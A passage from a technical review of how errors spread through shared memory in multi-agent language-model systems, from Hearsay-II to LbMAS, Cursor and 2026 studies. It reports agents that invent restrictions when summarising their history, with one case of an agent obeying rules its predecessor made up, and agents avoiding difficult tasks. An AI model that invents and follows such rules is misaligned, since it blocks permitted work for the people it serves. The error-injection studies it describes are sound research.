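### How sceptical should a node be?

Hearsay-II was slow to run and hard to rearrange, so Lesser and Corkill built the Distributed Vehicle Monitoring Testbed, a simulated network of blackboard nodes that tracked vehicles by sound. Each node grouped signals that had a common source, combined the groups into vehicles, and combined vehicles into patterns such as a formation. A sensor could miss a sound, report one that did not exist, or misreport a sound's position or frequency. The testbed also kept the correct interpretation on a hidden board, so the experimenters could measure how each message affected the node that received it.

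Corkill and Lesser ruled out a central controller because the network had to keep working if any part of it failed. Instead, they gave each node a role that set out in general terms what areas and levels to work on, what to send to whom, and how much authority other nodes' requests carried. The node worked out the details from its own data. It could depart from its role, for example if the data for its preferred work was poor and the data for other work was good.

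Several settings controlled how a node handled the hypotheses it received. One set the minimum rating for accepting a hypothesis. A credibility weight could then reduce the rating according to who had sent it. A focusing weight determined how strongly received hypotheses influenced what the node worked on next. The experimenters could therefore have a node accept a hypothesis without changing what it worked on. In the outage, the release agent could have accepted that the database was full and still have searched the whole release for faults, not just the parts that involved the database.

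No single degree of scepticism was best across the experiments. Fixed weights prevented distraction when there was a lasting reason to trust one node less, such as error-prone sensors. But often nobody could predict which node would have the better information, and Lesser concludes that the nodes then have to work out how sceptical to be as they go. A node that heavily discounts its neighbours' results is hard to distract, but it makes little use of information that could correct its own mistakes.

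Putting one node in charge of combining the others' results didn't clearly help either, though the researchers had expected such a hierarchy to do better than a network of equals. Lesser's explanation is that the top node could not use its wider view. For example, it could not join a track covering times 3 to 5 with one covering times 6 to 10, even when speed, position and vehicle type all matched, because its modules could join only tracks that overlapped in time. An orchestrator that sees every agent's findings is likewise of limited use if it cannot work out how they fit together.

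A later method, partial global planning, made the nodes' work much more coherent, according to Lesser. Nodes told one another what they intended to work on next, in what order and for how long, and rearranged their plans to avoid duplication and supply useful results in time. But having every node exchange plans with every other took too much computation, even with only 13 nodes.

The method also assumed that a node's work was less likely to be correct if it was unconnected with any other node's work. That is reasonable when neighbouring sensors should detect the same vehicle. In the outage, this assumption would have counted against the network agent's finding about the rejected certificate, which no other agent had seen.

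### How much does agreement prove?

All these methods rely on nodes detecting inconsistent results. Lesser and Corkill warn that a network with low-quality knowledge cannot detect subtle inconsistencies and may never reach an acceptable answer. Even a module with enough knowledge to detect every inconsistency will produce a wrong result if its inputs are false but consistent.

The testbed probably made this look less dangerous than it is. It simulated the modules' mistakes statistically, so modules with the same faulty knowledge did not make the same errors together. Lesser and Corkill acknowledge this limitation. It matters for agents that are copies of one language model, because they tend to err together.

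Thirteen years after the approach appeared, Carver and Lesser observed in *A First Step Toward the Formal Analysis of Solution Quality* (1994) that nobody had formally analysed how good its answers were. They compared a distributed system with a central one that has all the data and uses the same methods. An interpretation is a set of hypotheses that together explain the data, and it is acceptable if every hypothesis in it is rated at or above a chosen threshold.

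In their model, a node records an open question whenever one of its hypotheses depends on another node. Interpretations of an overlapping area must agree, a track that leaves one area must continue in the next, and evidence that should exist in another node's area must be there. Their first theorem says that, for every set of data,

acceptable(central interpretation) ⇒ acceptable(distributed interpretation)

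provided that two conditions hold. Each node must construct every interpretation that its own data could support and calculate the exact probabilities. The nodes must also settle the open questions about their best interpretation, and if it is still not acceptable, go on settling questions until they have an acceptable one or no questions remain.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the central system finds an acceptable interpretation, but the distributed system ends with a hypothesis below the threshold. Some node must have constructed at least part of the central system's better explanation of the same data, because the nodes construct every explanation they can. If that node rated it too low, another node must have the missing evidence, so a question about it remains open. But the nodes are not allowed to stop while such a question remains.

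Carver and Lesser call this a "somewhat weak result" because the two systems may accept different interpretations. In one of their examples, two of four nodes agree on an interpretation that passes the threshold, so they stop. The other two nodes have evidence that might have made a rival interpretation the best. To guarantee the same answer as the central system, the nodes would have to settle every question about every hypothesis. The release agent's support for entry 1 similarly ended the inquiry before anyone had weighed the certificate.

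Under the second theorem, the guarantee disappears if nodes construct only some of the possible interpretations. Dividing the data changes which hypotheses they construct, and therefore the ratings. Extra work doesn't reliably fix this, because it can lower the rating of an interpretation that the central system accepted until it falls below the threshold, without making the final answer any more likely to be the best one. The theorem usually applies to real systems, because the number of possible explanations grows too fast to construct them all.

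What remains is a probability. Let C mean that the central system accepts an interpretation and D that the distributed system does. Carver and Lesser separate the cases in which the two systems choose the same interpretation from those in which they differ:

P(D | C) = P(D | C, same) P(same | C) + P(D | C, different) P(different | C)

Carver and Lesser prove that P(D | C, same) is at least the probability that the hypotheses accepted by the central system would still pass if it had calculated their ratings exactly. Researchers could measure that probability by experiment in tasks small enough to calculate the ratings exactly. Carver and Lesser have only a weak bound for the cases in which the systems differ.

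Language model agents do not list every explanation of their evidence or calculate exact probabilities, so the first theorem does not apply to them. Carver and Lesser also note that the central system's answer can be wrong, even when it is the most probable explanation of the available data, if the data is unusual or the system's model of the domain is poor.

### When a wrong result leads to an action

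Sharing tentative results was a reasonable risk in vehicle tracking because the task is commutative, a term Lesser and Corkill take from the computer scientist Nils Nilsson. In a commutative system, any action that is possible now remains possible later, and the actions possible now lead to the same state in whatever order the system performs them. Adding a false vehicle to the map does not stop a node from adding the true one later. Lesser says that poor coordination on such a task therefore only delays the answer.

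The delay can still matter because, as Lesser and Corkill point out, the choice of what to work on is not commutative. A node cannot recover the time it spends on a false lead, and the map may come too late to be useful. Mobile sensors would add a second exception, because a sensor sent to the wrong place needs time to return. The experiments used only stationary sensors, so they do not show how well the approach works when a wrong hypothesis causes something to physically move.

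Lesser also reports that the approach worked in two planning tasks, fighting forest fires and restoring circuits in a communications network. In the first, agents negotiated over lending each other bulldozers. They exchanged tentative plans, so they could correct a mistake before sending a bulldozer to the wrong fire.

A log shared by language model agents meets the first condition for commutativity if agents only add to it. Entry 1 does not prevent an agent from writing "the certificate has expired" later. The log does not meet the second, because the order of the entries changes what agents write. The network agent described the payment errors as a side effect only because it had read entries 1 and 2 first.

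The repair agent's actions can also fail the first condition. The agent can reverse the rollback by releasing the new code again, although the outage would last longer. If it had instead restored the database from a backup made at 13:45, any orders placed since then would be lost unless another copy existed, and correcting entry 1 would not bring them back.

Irreversible actions also make weak checking more dangerous. Agents that are only building up an explanation can discover a subtle inconsistency late and still correct the result, but they have to discover it before they take an irreversible action. Confirming that the database is full would not expose the error in entry 1. The repair agent has to check the database itself to see what is holding the connections before it restores the backup, no matter how many log entries agree with entry 1.

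## Which blackboard safeguards do today's language model systems keep?

An agent that reads entry 1 in the outage log sees a sentence and perhaps the name of its writer. A Hearsay-II module that read a hypothesis could also use its rating, links to the evidence for it, and the competing hypotheses about the same stretch of sound. Six features of the blackboard design helped to contain errors: structured entries, credibility ratings, recorded derivations, rival answers kept side by side, explicit scheduling, and retraction. Hearsay-II supported retraction only in part, since it could reject a hypothesis but did not re-rate the hypotheses based on it.

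### Logs, state objects, guides and files

The simplest shared memory is a log of messages. MetaGPT (Hong et al., 2024) is an early example. Its agents play roles in a software company, such as product manager and engineer. They publish their work to a shared message pool, and each agent picks out the kinds of message its role needs. *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (Han and Zhang, 2025) describes the pool as an aid to storing knowledge, in contrast to a blackboard that carries all communication between agents.

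A state object has more structure. LangChain's documentation for LangGraph, a library for building agent systems, describes a set of named slots called channels. In most of them, a new value replaces the old one. Suppose the outage team had a channel called "root cause". If the database agent wrote "the release" and the network agent then wrote "the certificate", only the certificate would remain. The developer can prevent this with a reducer, a function that combines the old value with the new one, for example by appending messages to a list. The structure controls the form of an entry, but LangChain notes that any step in the program can write to any channel, including channels outside the input that step declared.

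Some stores outlast a single task. Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, gives its agents a folder called the Field Guide, which Wilson Lin describes in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*. The agents decide what goes in, subject only to a line limit, and the system inserts the folder's index into every new agent's prompt. The folder is meant to record surprises so that later agents do not have to rediscover them. A wrong line in the index would reach every agent that started afterwards. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (2026) instead proposes a store of ratings, in which agents score what they encounter against a common rubric and the system pools scores for the same thing.

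Coding agents mostly share files. In Carlini's compiler project, agents claimed tasks by writing small text files to a common folder, without an orchestrator to assign the work. If two agents claimed the same task, the version control program git forced the later one to choose another.

Anthropic's agent teams use a task list in which one task can wait for others. The rollback could wait for a diagnosis, but it would be released as soon as an agent marked the diagnosis complete, even if it was wrong, unless the developer had added a check that blocked completion. The software also shows an agent when a message came from another agent and not from the user, which helps with entries that credit a decision to the wrong person.

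### How LbMAS works

Han and Zhang built LbMAS, which they call the first blackboard system made of language model agents. It answers one question at a time. A language model first invents several experts suited to the question, each with an identity and a short description. Five other agents are available for every question:

| Agent | Task |
|---|---|
| Planner | Plan the solution and split up complex questions |
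| Decider | Judge whether the board holds enough for an answer and, if so, give it |
| Critic | Point out errors and make the agents responsible reconsider |
| Conflict-resolver | Find messages that contradict each other and name their writers |
| Cleaner | Remove useless or redundant messages |

The system then works in rounds:

1. The control unit, itself a language model, reads the question, the board and the agents' descriptions, and selects agents for the round.
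2. The selected agents act in turn. Each receives the whole public board as its prompt, and the system adds its message before the next agent acts.
3. If the decider gives an answer, the process ends. Otherwise another round begins, up to a maximum of four in the main experiments.

An agent that acts late in a round therefore reads what other agents wrote earlier in that round, as the release agent read entry 1. Agents have no memories of their own, so the board is their only record of what has happened.

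When the conflict-resolver names two agents that disagree, they can also discuss the disagreement in a private space on the board, and each then writes a new message on the public board. In the outage, the conflict-resolver would have had little to resolve, because the network agent had described the payment errors as a side effect and appeared to agree with entry 1. The critic would have had to notice that nothing in the log showed the release was to blame.

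If the rounds end without an answer from the decider, the agents vote. Each gives an answer aᵢ based on the board, and the system chooses the one with the highest score

V(aᵢ) = Σ sim(aᵢ, aⱼ), added up over all the other answers aⱼ

where sim measures how similar two answers are. Suppose three agents blame the release and one blames the certificate. If any two of the three answers have a similarity of 0.9, and each has a similarity of 0.2 to the fourth, then the release answers score 2.0 each and the certificate scores 0.6.

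This score measures only agreement, so three agents that read the same wrong entry count as much as three that investigated separately. Hearsay-II rated a complete sentence by how well its words matched the sound, so more copies of a wrong sentence would not have raised its rating.

### Does the LbMAS board improve the answers?

Han and Zhang tested LbMAS on six sets of questions in general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. The system randomly assigned each agent one of two open models, Llama 3.1 or Qwen 2.5. They mainly compared LbMAS with chain of thought, in which a single model writes out its reasoning before it answers. ChatEval, another multi-agent system, has its agents debate.

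| System | Average of six sets (%) | GPQA-Diamond, graduate-level science (%) | MATH, mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LbMAS | 81.68 | 54.04 | 72.80 |
| ChatEval | 80.56 | 51.26 | 70.20 |
| Qwen with chain of thought | 80.09 | 44.94 | 76.40 |
| Llama with chain of thought | 74.60 | 35.35 | 62.20 |

Han and Zhang report a gain of 4.33 points over chain of thought, averaged across the two single models. The gain over Qwen, the better of the two, is 1.59 points, nearly all of it from GPQA-Diamond. Choosing every answer by vote made almost no difference, with an average of 81.65.

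When all its agents ran on Llama, LbMAS scored 58.4% on MATH, while a single Llama model with chain of thought scored 62.2%. It also scored lower on GSM8K, which has easier problems, with 92.57% against 94.84%. When all its agents ran on Qwen, LbMAS scored 78.6% on MATH, compared with 76.4% for a single Qwen model. The mixed group scored 72.8%, almost six points below the all-Qwen group, so the critic and the conflict-resolver did not make up for the weaker model's contributions.

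That is the closest the main experiments come to testing an unreliable contributor. They include no faulty or hostile agent, so the results do not show whether the critic would catch a persistent liar or whether the cleaner would delete a true entry on a liar's advice.

Agreement was also a poor guide to accuracy across subjects. All the agents agreed on 52.5% of the GPQA-Diamond questions but only 29.4% of the MATH questions, even though LbMAS was right far more often on MATH.

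The control unit saved computation without making the answers more accurate. When Han and Zhang removed it and let each agent decide whether to respond, the system processed roughly three to four and a half times as much text, while accuracy changed by about half a point at most. Scheduling in Hearsay-II had both saved computation and improved accuracy. Its scheduler chose an action together with the hypothesis to work on. The LbMAS control unit chooses only the agent, which then reads the whole board, so the control unit cannot keep a wrong entry from reaching that agent.

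In another test, the cleaner marked redundant messages instead of deleting them, and accuracy fell by between 0.5 and 1.6 points. Han and Zhang conclude that the board needs managing, but the largest drop is only eight questions out of 500, and changing the maximum number of rounds moved the score on the same questions between 71.6% and 74.8% with no steady trend. Deletion could still plausibly help, because a marked message in LbMAS stays in every agent's prompt. In Hearsay-II, a rejected hypothesis did little harm because a module read only the hypotheses that concerned it.

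However, deleting an entry does not retract what other agents concluded from it. If the cleaner deleted entry 1, entry 2 would remain, and nothing on the board would show where the release agent got the idea.

### Keeping the helpers apart

*LLM-based Multi-Agent Blackboard System for Information Discovery in Data Science* (Salemi, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that stops agents from reading each other's answers. The system answers questions from large collections of data files, and each file agent studies one group of files in advance. The main agent posts a request on a blackboard without addressing it to a particular agent, and any file agent that judges it can help replies. The replies go to a separate board that only the main agent can read, to prevent "cross-influence" among the file agents. In one example, three of eight file agents replied, and together they identified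 every file the question required.

With this arrangement, the release agent in the outage would have searched the release without having seen entry 1. The network agent would have reported the rejected certificate without two other entries to explain it away. But no helper could have corrected another, so the main agent would have had to notice the conflict by itself.

Salemi and colleagues compared the blackboard with a version in which the main agent assigned requests to helpers by name. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the blackboard averaged 28.5% over three benchmarks and the other version averaged 24.0%. With Claude 4 Opus, the averages were 31.4% and 27.6%. The relative gain was largest on astronomy questions, which had the most files to search (1,556). Gemini's score on them more than doubled, from 8.5% to 18.0%.

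On a sample of 50 questions, the blackboard cost 1.8 times as much per question because it processed more text, and the extra help may account for some of the gain. The comparison changed who chose the helpers, so it supports letting agents volunteer. It does not measure the benefit of keeping their answers apart, because it did not change who could read them.

### Scoring rival drafts

Among the 2026 designs, ARIADNE comes closest to Hearsay-II. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ARIADNE*, use it to write programs for programming contests. It stores the problem's constraints, possible strategies, counterexamples and notes on repairs in separate parts of the board. It also keeps rival drafts of the program in a tree, where each draft develops an earlier one. The system tests each draft and gives it a score:

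R = 0.6 R(correctness) + 0.2 R(efficiency) + 0.2 R(code quality)

To choose which draft v should lead to next, the scheduler calculates a value for each draft u that follows from it:

UCB(u) = X̄(u) + C √(ln(N(v) + 1) / N(u))

Here X̄(u) is the average score the search has obtained through u, N counts visits to a draft, and C determines how strongly the search favours rarely visited drafts. Suppose C is 0.5 and the search has visited v ten times. A draft with an average of 0.8 and nine visits gets a value of about 1.06, while one with an average of 0.6 and one visit gets about 1.37, so the search is more likely to try the weaker draft next. This limits distraction much as Hearsay-II's scheduler did when it gave less weight to highly rated hypotheses that no module had extended.

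ARIADNE solved seven of the 13 problems in a regional contest when allowed five attempts at each, while the best competing system solved five. The systems differ in too many ways to attribute this gap to the board alone. The scores also depend on the tests, some of which ARIADNE's own agents write. A wrong test could fail a correct draft, and that verdict would then reach later drafts through the board.

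A contest program can be scored by running it. Without such a test, designers have to get ratings elsewhere. The textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) gives each blackboard entry an author, a time and a confidence, and resolves conflicts in favor of the entry with the higher confidence. Hearsay-II used ratings to decide which competing hypothesis to pursue first, and it kept the others. Under Roitman's rule, the database agent could have eliminated the certificate from consideration by reporting higher confidence in its "root cause" than the network agent reported in its finding.

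Other designs add structure without ratings. *Towards Faithful Sentimental Image Captioning via Evidence-Aware Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) describes SEA-Cap, an image-captioning system whose agents read only the fields they need and write messages in a fixed format, partly to reduce the spread of errors. The original image stays unchanged on the board, so later agents can check a caption against it, as VERIFY checked words against the recording.

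### What coding teams gave up for speed

*Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, by Wilson Lin, describes how Cursor first gave its agents equal roles and had them coordinate through a shared file that showed who was doing what. An agent had to lock the file before changing it, but agents held locks too long or failed to release them, and 20 agents did the work of two or three. Cursor then replaced the locks with a rule that rejected outdated writes. This made the system more robust, but the agents avoided difficult tasks. Cursor restored explicit control by dividing the agents into planners, which create tasks, and workers, which carry them out.

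Cursor then removed two checks, according to Wilson Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases*. The first was an integrator agent that controlled the quality of all incoming work. It became a bottleneck when there were hundreds of workers. The second was a requirement that every commit, or saved set of changes, be completely correct. A single typo could halt the whole system, because many agents rushed to fix it and got in one another's way.

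Without these checks, the system reached about 1,000 commits an hour. Wilson Lin reports that the error rate stayed small and steady but gives no figure. Lin recommends having an agent repair the remaining errors in a separate copy of the code before release. This is close to Lesser and Corkill's approach, in which only the final answer has to be accurate. It suits code because compilers and tests keep exposing mistakes, whereas an incident log has no comparable check to show that entry 1 is false.

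Late in the compiler project, new features often broke old ones, so Carlini introduced stricter tests to stop commits from breaking existing code. Carlini also gave the agents a standard of comparison that didn't depend on their own opinions, the established compiler GCC. The test program compiled most of the Linux kernel's files with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the fault was not in the files that the agents' compiler had compiled.

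Cursor's newer system restores some checks without making every agent wait. Planners record decisions in shared design documents, and code that depends on a decision includes a compiler-checked reference to it. If planners contradict each other, another agent reconciles the documents, and the references carry the result to the affected code. Several reviewers also examine the work, some seeing everything the worker wrote and others only the code, on the theory that they will miss different things.

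Wilson Lin tested the old and new systems by having each rebuild the SQLite database program from its manual. With the Grok 4.5 model, the old system accumulated more than 70,000 conflicts between changes before Cursor paused it in its second hour. The new one had fewer than 1,000 in four hours. Across four combinations of models, the new system passed between 73% and 85% of a hidden test suite in that time, and the old one between 11% and 77%. Cursor had changed the planning, reviewing and version control together, so the experiment does not show how much each change contributed.

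### The designs compared

In this table, "no" means that the design's description includes no such mechanism.

| Design | Structured entries | Credibility ratings | Recorded derivations | Rival answers kept | Explicit scheduling | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearsay-II | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly: marks rejected hypotheses |
| LangGraph state object | Yes | No | No | Only where a reducer keeps them | Yes, in the developer's graph | No |
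| LbMAS | No | No | No | Until an agent revises or deletes them | Yes, by a language model | Partly: deletes single messages |
| Salemi and colleagues | Partly | No | Partly: links replies to requests | Yes, for the main agent | Partly: helpers volunteer | No |
| ARIADNE | Yes | Yes, for drafts | Yes, between drafts | Yes | Yes | No |
| Claude agent teams | Yes, for tasks | No | Only the order of tasks | If the user asks for rival theories | Yes, by lead agent and task list | No |
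| Carlini's compiler team | Code and notes | No, but tests pass or fail code | Only the history of changes | No | No | Partly: git can restore old versions |
| Cursor's newer system | Code and design documents | No | Yes, from code to decisions | No, it reconciles them | Yes, by planners | Partly: changed decisions reach dependent code |

The designers explain several of the gaps. Salemi and colleagues gave up a common board for replies to keep the helpers independent, LbMAS deletes messages to shorten prompts, and Cursor accepted temporary errors to get more work done. Carlini, by contrast, had not yet tried an orchestrator and calls the system an early prototype. The lack of credibility ratings in LbMAS also doesn't seem to be a deliberate trade-off. Han and Zhang list the few types of agent, the simple way of creating experts and the need to study the board further as limitations, but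 they don't mention ratings.

Even systems that keep detailed records often omit derivations. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) finds that systems commonly record sources and tool calls but seldom connect them to particular claims, stored memories and other agents' work. *MemLineage* (2026) describes a fuller record, in which each entry includes its writer, a level of trust and the earlier entries it came from. With such a record, entry 2 in the outage would have listed entry 1 as its parent, and the network agent could have seen that the two findings were not independent.

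## How far does one agent's honest mistake spread?

In the outage, one wrong guess led to two more wrong entries and a useless rollback. In another team the same guess might have gone no further than the agent that made it. How far a wrong entry spreads depends mostly on how many agents read it, how many of those rely on it, and how many write something based on it.

### A simple model

Suppose that r agents read each wrong entry, a fraction a of them rely on it, and a fraction w of those write a new entry derived from it. Each wrong entry then produces, on average,

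R = r × a × w

new ones. If R is above 1, each generation of wrong entries is larger than the last. If R is below 1, the error dies out after an average of 1/(1 − R) entries, counting the original.

If somebody removes a fraction c of the wrong entries before another agent reads them, R falls to r × a × w × (1 − c). The numbers below are illustrative rather than measured.

| Team | r | a | w | c | R | Wrong entries |
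|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, no correction | 6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | About 13 after four generations, and rising |
| Large, with correction | 6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | About 10 in total |
| Small, no correction | 3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 | 2.5 in total |
| Small, with correction | 3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.36 | About 1.6 in total |

Correction stops the growth in the large team once it catches more than a third of the wrong entries. Catching 40% still leaves a total of about ten wrong entries, because R is only just below 1. Catching 60% would reduce the total to 2.5.

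A shared memory mainly raises r, the number of readers. A message to one agent has one reader, so R cannot exceed 1 even if that agent accepts everything it reads. Every other agent on the team can read an entry in a common log, and agents that have not started work yet will read a note kept for later tasks.

The model leaves out the fact that a team eventually runs out of agents to mislead. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, include this limit by following agents instead of entries. Let sᵢ(t) be the probability that agent i has adopted a particular false claim by round t. Then

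sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ) sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − Π(1 − β sⱼ(t))]

where the product Π runs over every agent j whose output agent i reads. The number β is the chance that one agent's output persuades a reader in one round, and δ is the chance that an agent drops the claim. The factor (1 − sᵢ(t)) slows the spread as fewer unpersuaded agents remain.

If every agent reads k others, a rare false claim starts to spread when kβ is greater than δ. An agent that has adopted the claim can persuade others in every round until it drops the claim, so even a modest β is enough if agents seldom change their minds. When Xie and colleagues fitted the equation to teams in which all the agents talk to each other, they got β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025. With δ at that value, an agent keeps a false claim for 40 rounds on average.

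### Planting an error and watching it travel

Real mistakes are unpredictable, so researchers usually insert one and compare what follows. Xie and colleagues gave the first agent in a team a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. They counted the agents whose output relied on the notice, leaving out any that mentioned it only to reject it. In five of the six agent frameworks they tested, every agent relied on the notice. Some of those teams included an agent whose job was to review the work.

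That result probably overstates how far an ordinary mistake spreads, because the notice was part of the first agent's standing instructions, which models learn to obey. When Xie and colleagues inserted a bare false claim as an ordinary message, it seldom reached the final output. The main exception was the MetaGPT framework on logic and calculation problems, where the claim got through in 46.7% of runs.

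Where an error started mattered as much as how it was worded. In two of the frameworks, a supervisor passes work to and from the other agents. An error that began with the supervisor reached the whole team. One that began with a worker reached only 9.7% of the team in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI, because it could spread further only if the supervisor adopted it. In a shared log without a supervisor, any worker can write to everyone, and no intermediary can stop an error from spreading.

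Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) made the comparison most relevant to shared memory in *From Local Errors to System Failures*. They ran each question with and without an inserted error, which they put either in the input shared by all the agents or in one agent's input. The questions required facts from several Wikipedia articles. The agent teams used three Qwen models in six arrangements, including a chain, a vote, a debate and a mesh in which agents exchange messages freely.

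When all the agents received a factual error, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. When only one agent received it, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points, even though that agent's output still went to others. In these teams, then, one agent's ordinary mistake was usually contained. A shared memory is dangerous because it can turn one agent's mistake into an input for all of them. An error in a log entry would probably do less damage than the error in this experiment's shared input, because agents have more reason to trust the task they were given than a colleague's finding.

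The largest Qwen model was the most accurate in every arrangement, but its accuracy still fell by 21 to 33 points when all its agents received the error. How the agents were arranged made a large difference for the 14-billion-parameter model. Its accuracy fell from 38% to 8% in the mesh, but only from 34% to 28% in a team with a feedback loop.

Yu and colleagues also tested the simple model's assumption that spread can be predicted from its parts. They measured how strongly each agent's output changed when its input contained an error, then combined these responses along the routes that messages took. The predicted ranking of the test conditions had an average correlation of 0.84 with the measured ranking, compared with 0.47 for a method that ignored intermediate steps. The predictions were only slightly better than that method's for the size of the change. Estimates of a and w may therefore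 help a designer choose between two arrangements, but the designer can't reliably use them to predict how many wrong entries will appear.

The same method helped find where a fault began. Yu and colleagues disabled one agent's function and tried to identify that agent from the team's messages. When they picked the agent whose work had deteriorated most, they were right 43% of the time. Subtracting the deterioration each agent had inherited from others raised their accuracy to 77%.

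These experiments build on two lines of work from 2025. Yu and colleagues cite Huang and colleagues' study of teams with faulty agents for the point that an agent may reject, revise or adopt a misleading message, and that the team's arrangement then determines who receives its response. The newer figures show how much that arrangement can matter. Cemri and colleagues, as summarised by Xie and colleagues, examined more than 1,600 records of multi-agent runs and sorted the failures into 14 kinds, grouped under system design, misalignment between agents, and verification. Their catalogue remains a useful guide to what goes wrong, but a count of failures by kind does not measure how far any one of them spread.

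### Does a bigger team multiply errors?

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reported that teams amplify errors by up to 17.2 times, but this does not mean that one mistake turns into seventeen. The study compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Every arrangement had the same tools and the same total computing budget.

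| Arrangement | Who reads whose work | Error amplification | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Not applicable | 1.0 | 46.6 |
| Independent | No agent reads another's; a final step joins the outputs | 17.2 | 37.0 |
| Decentralised | Every agent reads every other's | 7.8 | 47.7 |
| Hybrid | An orchestrator reads all, and some agents read each other's | 5.1 | 45.2 |
| Centralised | An orchestrator reads all | 4.4 | 46.3 |

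The amplification factor estimates the extra work that coordination failures cause, based on the text the agents produce. It does not count wrong answers. The highest value comes from the one arrangement in which agents never read each other's work, so that value cannot measure one agent misleading another. The final step in that arrangement joins the outputs without comparing them, which leaves each agent's errors in place.

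The proportion of failed tasks rose much less, from 53.4% for a single agent to 63.0% for independent agents, a factor of about 1.2, and it hardly changed in the other teams. After Kim and colleagues controlled for efficiency, cost and task, the amplification factor had no statistically significant effect on success.

In the study's three arrangements where an orchestrator or other agents checked the work, factual errors fell by 22.7% on average. With an orchestrator, agents left out relevant earlier information in 8.3% of cases, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% for single agents. But the hybrid teams, which exchanged the most messages per task, made more cumulative calculation errors than single agents because rounding mistakes passed from one agent to the next.

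The models in that study date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be better at resisting another agent's mistake. In Anthropic's experiment with facts divided among four agents, Mythos 5 groups did far better than groups running the other models, so a rate measured on one model may not hold for another.

### Why agents adopt each other's mistakes

With most of the models in Anthropic's experiment, groups of agents failed on problems that a single agent with all the facts could solve. This is also some of the best evidence for conformity, the tendency to agree with answers already given. Conformity may not be the whole explanation, since a group also fails if the agent holding the decisive fact does not state it clearly.

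Repetition makes conformity worse. In the equation used by Xie and colleagues, each agent that repeats a claim gives the reader another independent chance of adopting it. With β = 0.37, one source persuades a reader 37% of the time, two sources 60% and three 75%. The formula treats three agents that investigated separately the same as three that copied the same entry. It reproduced the measured spread closely, as we would expect if readers don't distinguish between these cases either, but many formulas can fit a rising curve. A direct test would show an agent the same finding several times in different words, without new evidence.

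Copies of one model can also make the same mistake without reading each other's work, much as many of Anthropic's agents independently chose the same branch name. A copy that checks another's work may find the error convincing for the same reason the first one did.

Using different models as a remedy has had inconsistent results. A weaker model makes more mistakes, though they may be different ones. Kim and colleagues tested 13 mixed teams on web research. With an orchestrator, the mixed teams scored an average of 12.6 points lower than teams made up entirely of the stronger model. Without an orchestrator, they scored 2 points higher, and most of that gain came from the stronger model in the mix.

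### How doubt disappears

Whether other agents adopt an entry also depends on how certain it sounds, and entries often sound more certain than their writers were. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, trace this to the form in which agents hand over their work. A database query, a filled-in field or a chosen plan records what the agent decided but not how close the decision was, so an agent that barely preferred one explanation can produce the same entry as one that was sure. When Shi and colleagues passed on a signal of the first agent's uncertainty along with its decision, overconfidence in the next agent fell for every model they tested.

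Summaries remove doubt that the original text expressed. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) describes memory software that turns a tentative remark into a flat statement, which agents then treat as established. The same thing happens without an attacker when a cautious remark goes out of date and nobody stores the correction. The phrasing swayed the agents, who accepted a bare assertion as readily as one with a named source, and even a forged authoritative source made no difference. Adding the author's name to entry 1 would therefore have done little if the entry still read "Root cause".

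A later agent cannot recover the lost doubt by thinking harder. *Meta-Cognitive Memory Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) puts the point in terms of probability. An agent that has only a summary m must average over all the histories h that could have produced it:

P(s | m) = Σ P(s | h) P(h | m)

where s is the true state of affairs. Suppose, purely for illustration, that half of all "root cause: the release" summaries rest on proof and half on a guess, and that the release is to blame in 95% of the proven cases and 40% of the guesses. A reader of the summary should then be 67.5% confident. That is too low for the proven cases and much too high for the guesses, and no amount of reasoning about the summary will tell the reader which kind it has.

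Summarising can also turn a fact into a rule. An agent that runs out of space in its context window often writes itself a summary and continues from that. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) gives the example of an agent that had one action rejected and recorded that such actions needed approval, although no such rule existed. In its tests, 1.2% to 2.4% of these summaries contained a restriction that nothing in the record supported, and 0.1% to 1.3% contained an unsupported permission. The true rates may be higher, because AI readers examined only summaries that an automatic rule had flagged.

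These percentages are small, but long tasks involve many summaries. At 2% per summary, a task with 50 of them would have a 64% chance of producing at least one invented rule, if the errors were independent. OpenAI has reported a case in which an agent obeyed task restrictions that its predecessor had made up.

### Why checking the finished summary is not enough

Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) found in *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* that inspecting summaries that agents have written freely can miss nearly everything. They studied hostile language rather than false facts, but they closely tracked how a summary affected later agents.

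The study generated 200 pairs of online discussions. The discussions in each pair differed only in whether the first agent to reply was told to be hostile or constructive. The remaining agents, which ran on GPT-4o mini, had neutral instructions and read a running summary along with the message they were answering. A classifier scored each text for toxicity from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the usual threshold for flagging it.

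Every summary passed, and those from the hostile discussions had an average score of only 0.085. Yet the messages agents wrote after reading them averaged 0.141, compared with 0.001 in the constructive discussions. A summary might leave out the insults but still describe a bitter argument, which would lead later agents to write with hostility. Some of the effect came from the message each agent was answering. When agents saw only the summary, the gap between hostile and constructive discussions fell from 0.140 to 0.097, and the average change across all later messages was 0.012.

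Cleaning worked much better before summarisation than after it. Rewriting suspect summaries reduced the gap from 0.140 to 0.086, while redacting or rewriting hostile messages before the system summarised them reduced it to less than 0.001. Once the hostility had become a neutral-sounding description, the classifier had little left to detect. Something similar should apply to doubt. A checker can preserve the word "suspect" if it sees "I suspect the release", but if it sees only "root cause: the release", it has no evidence that a doubt was removed.

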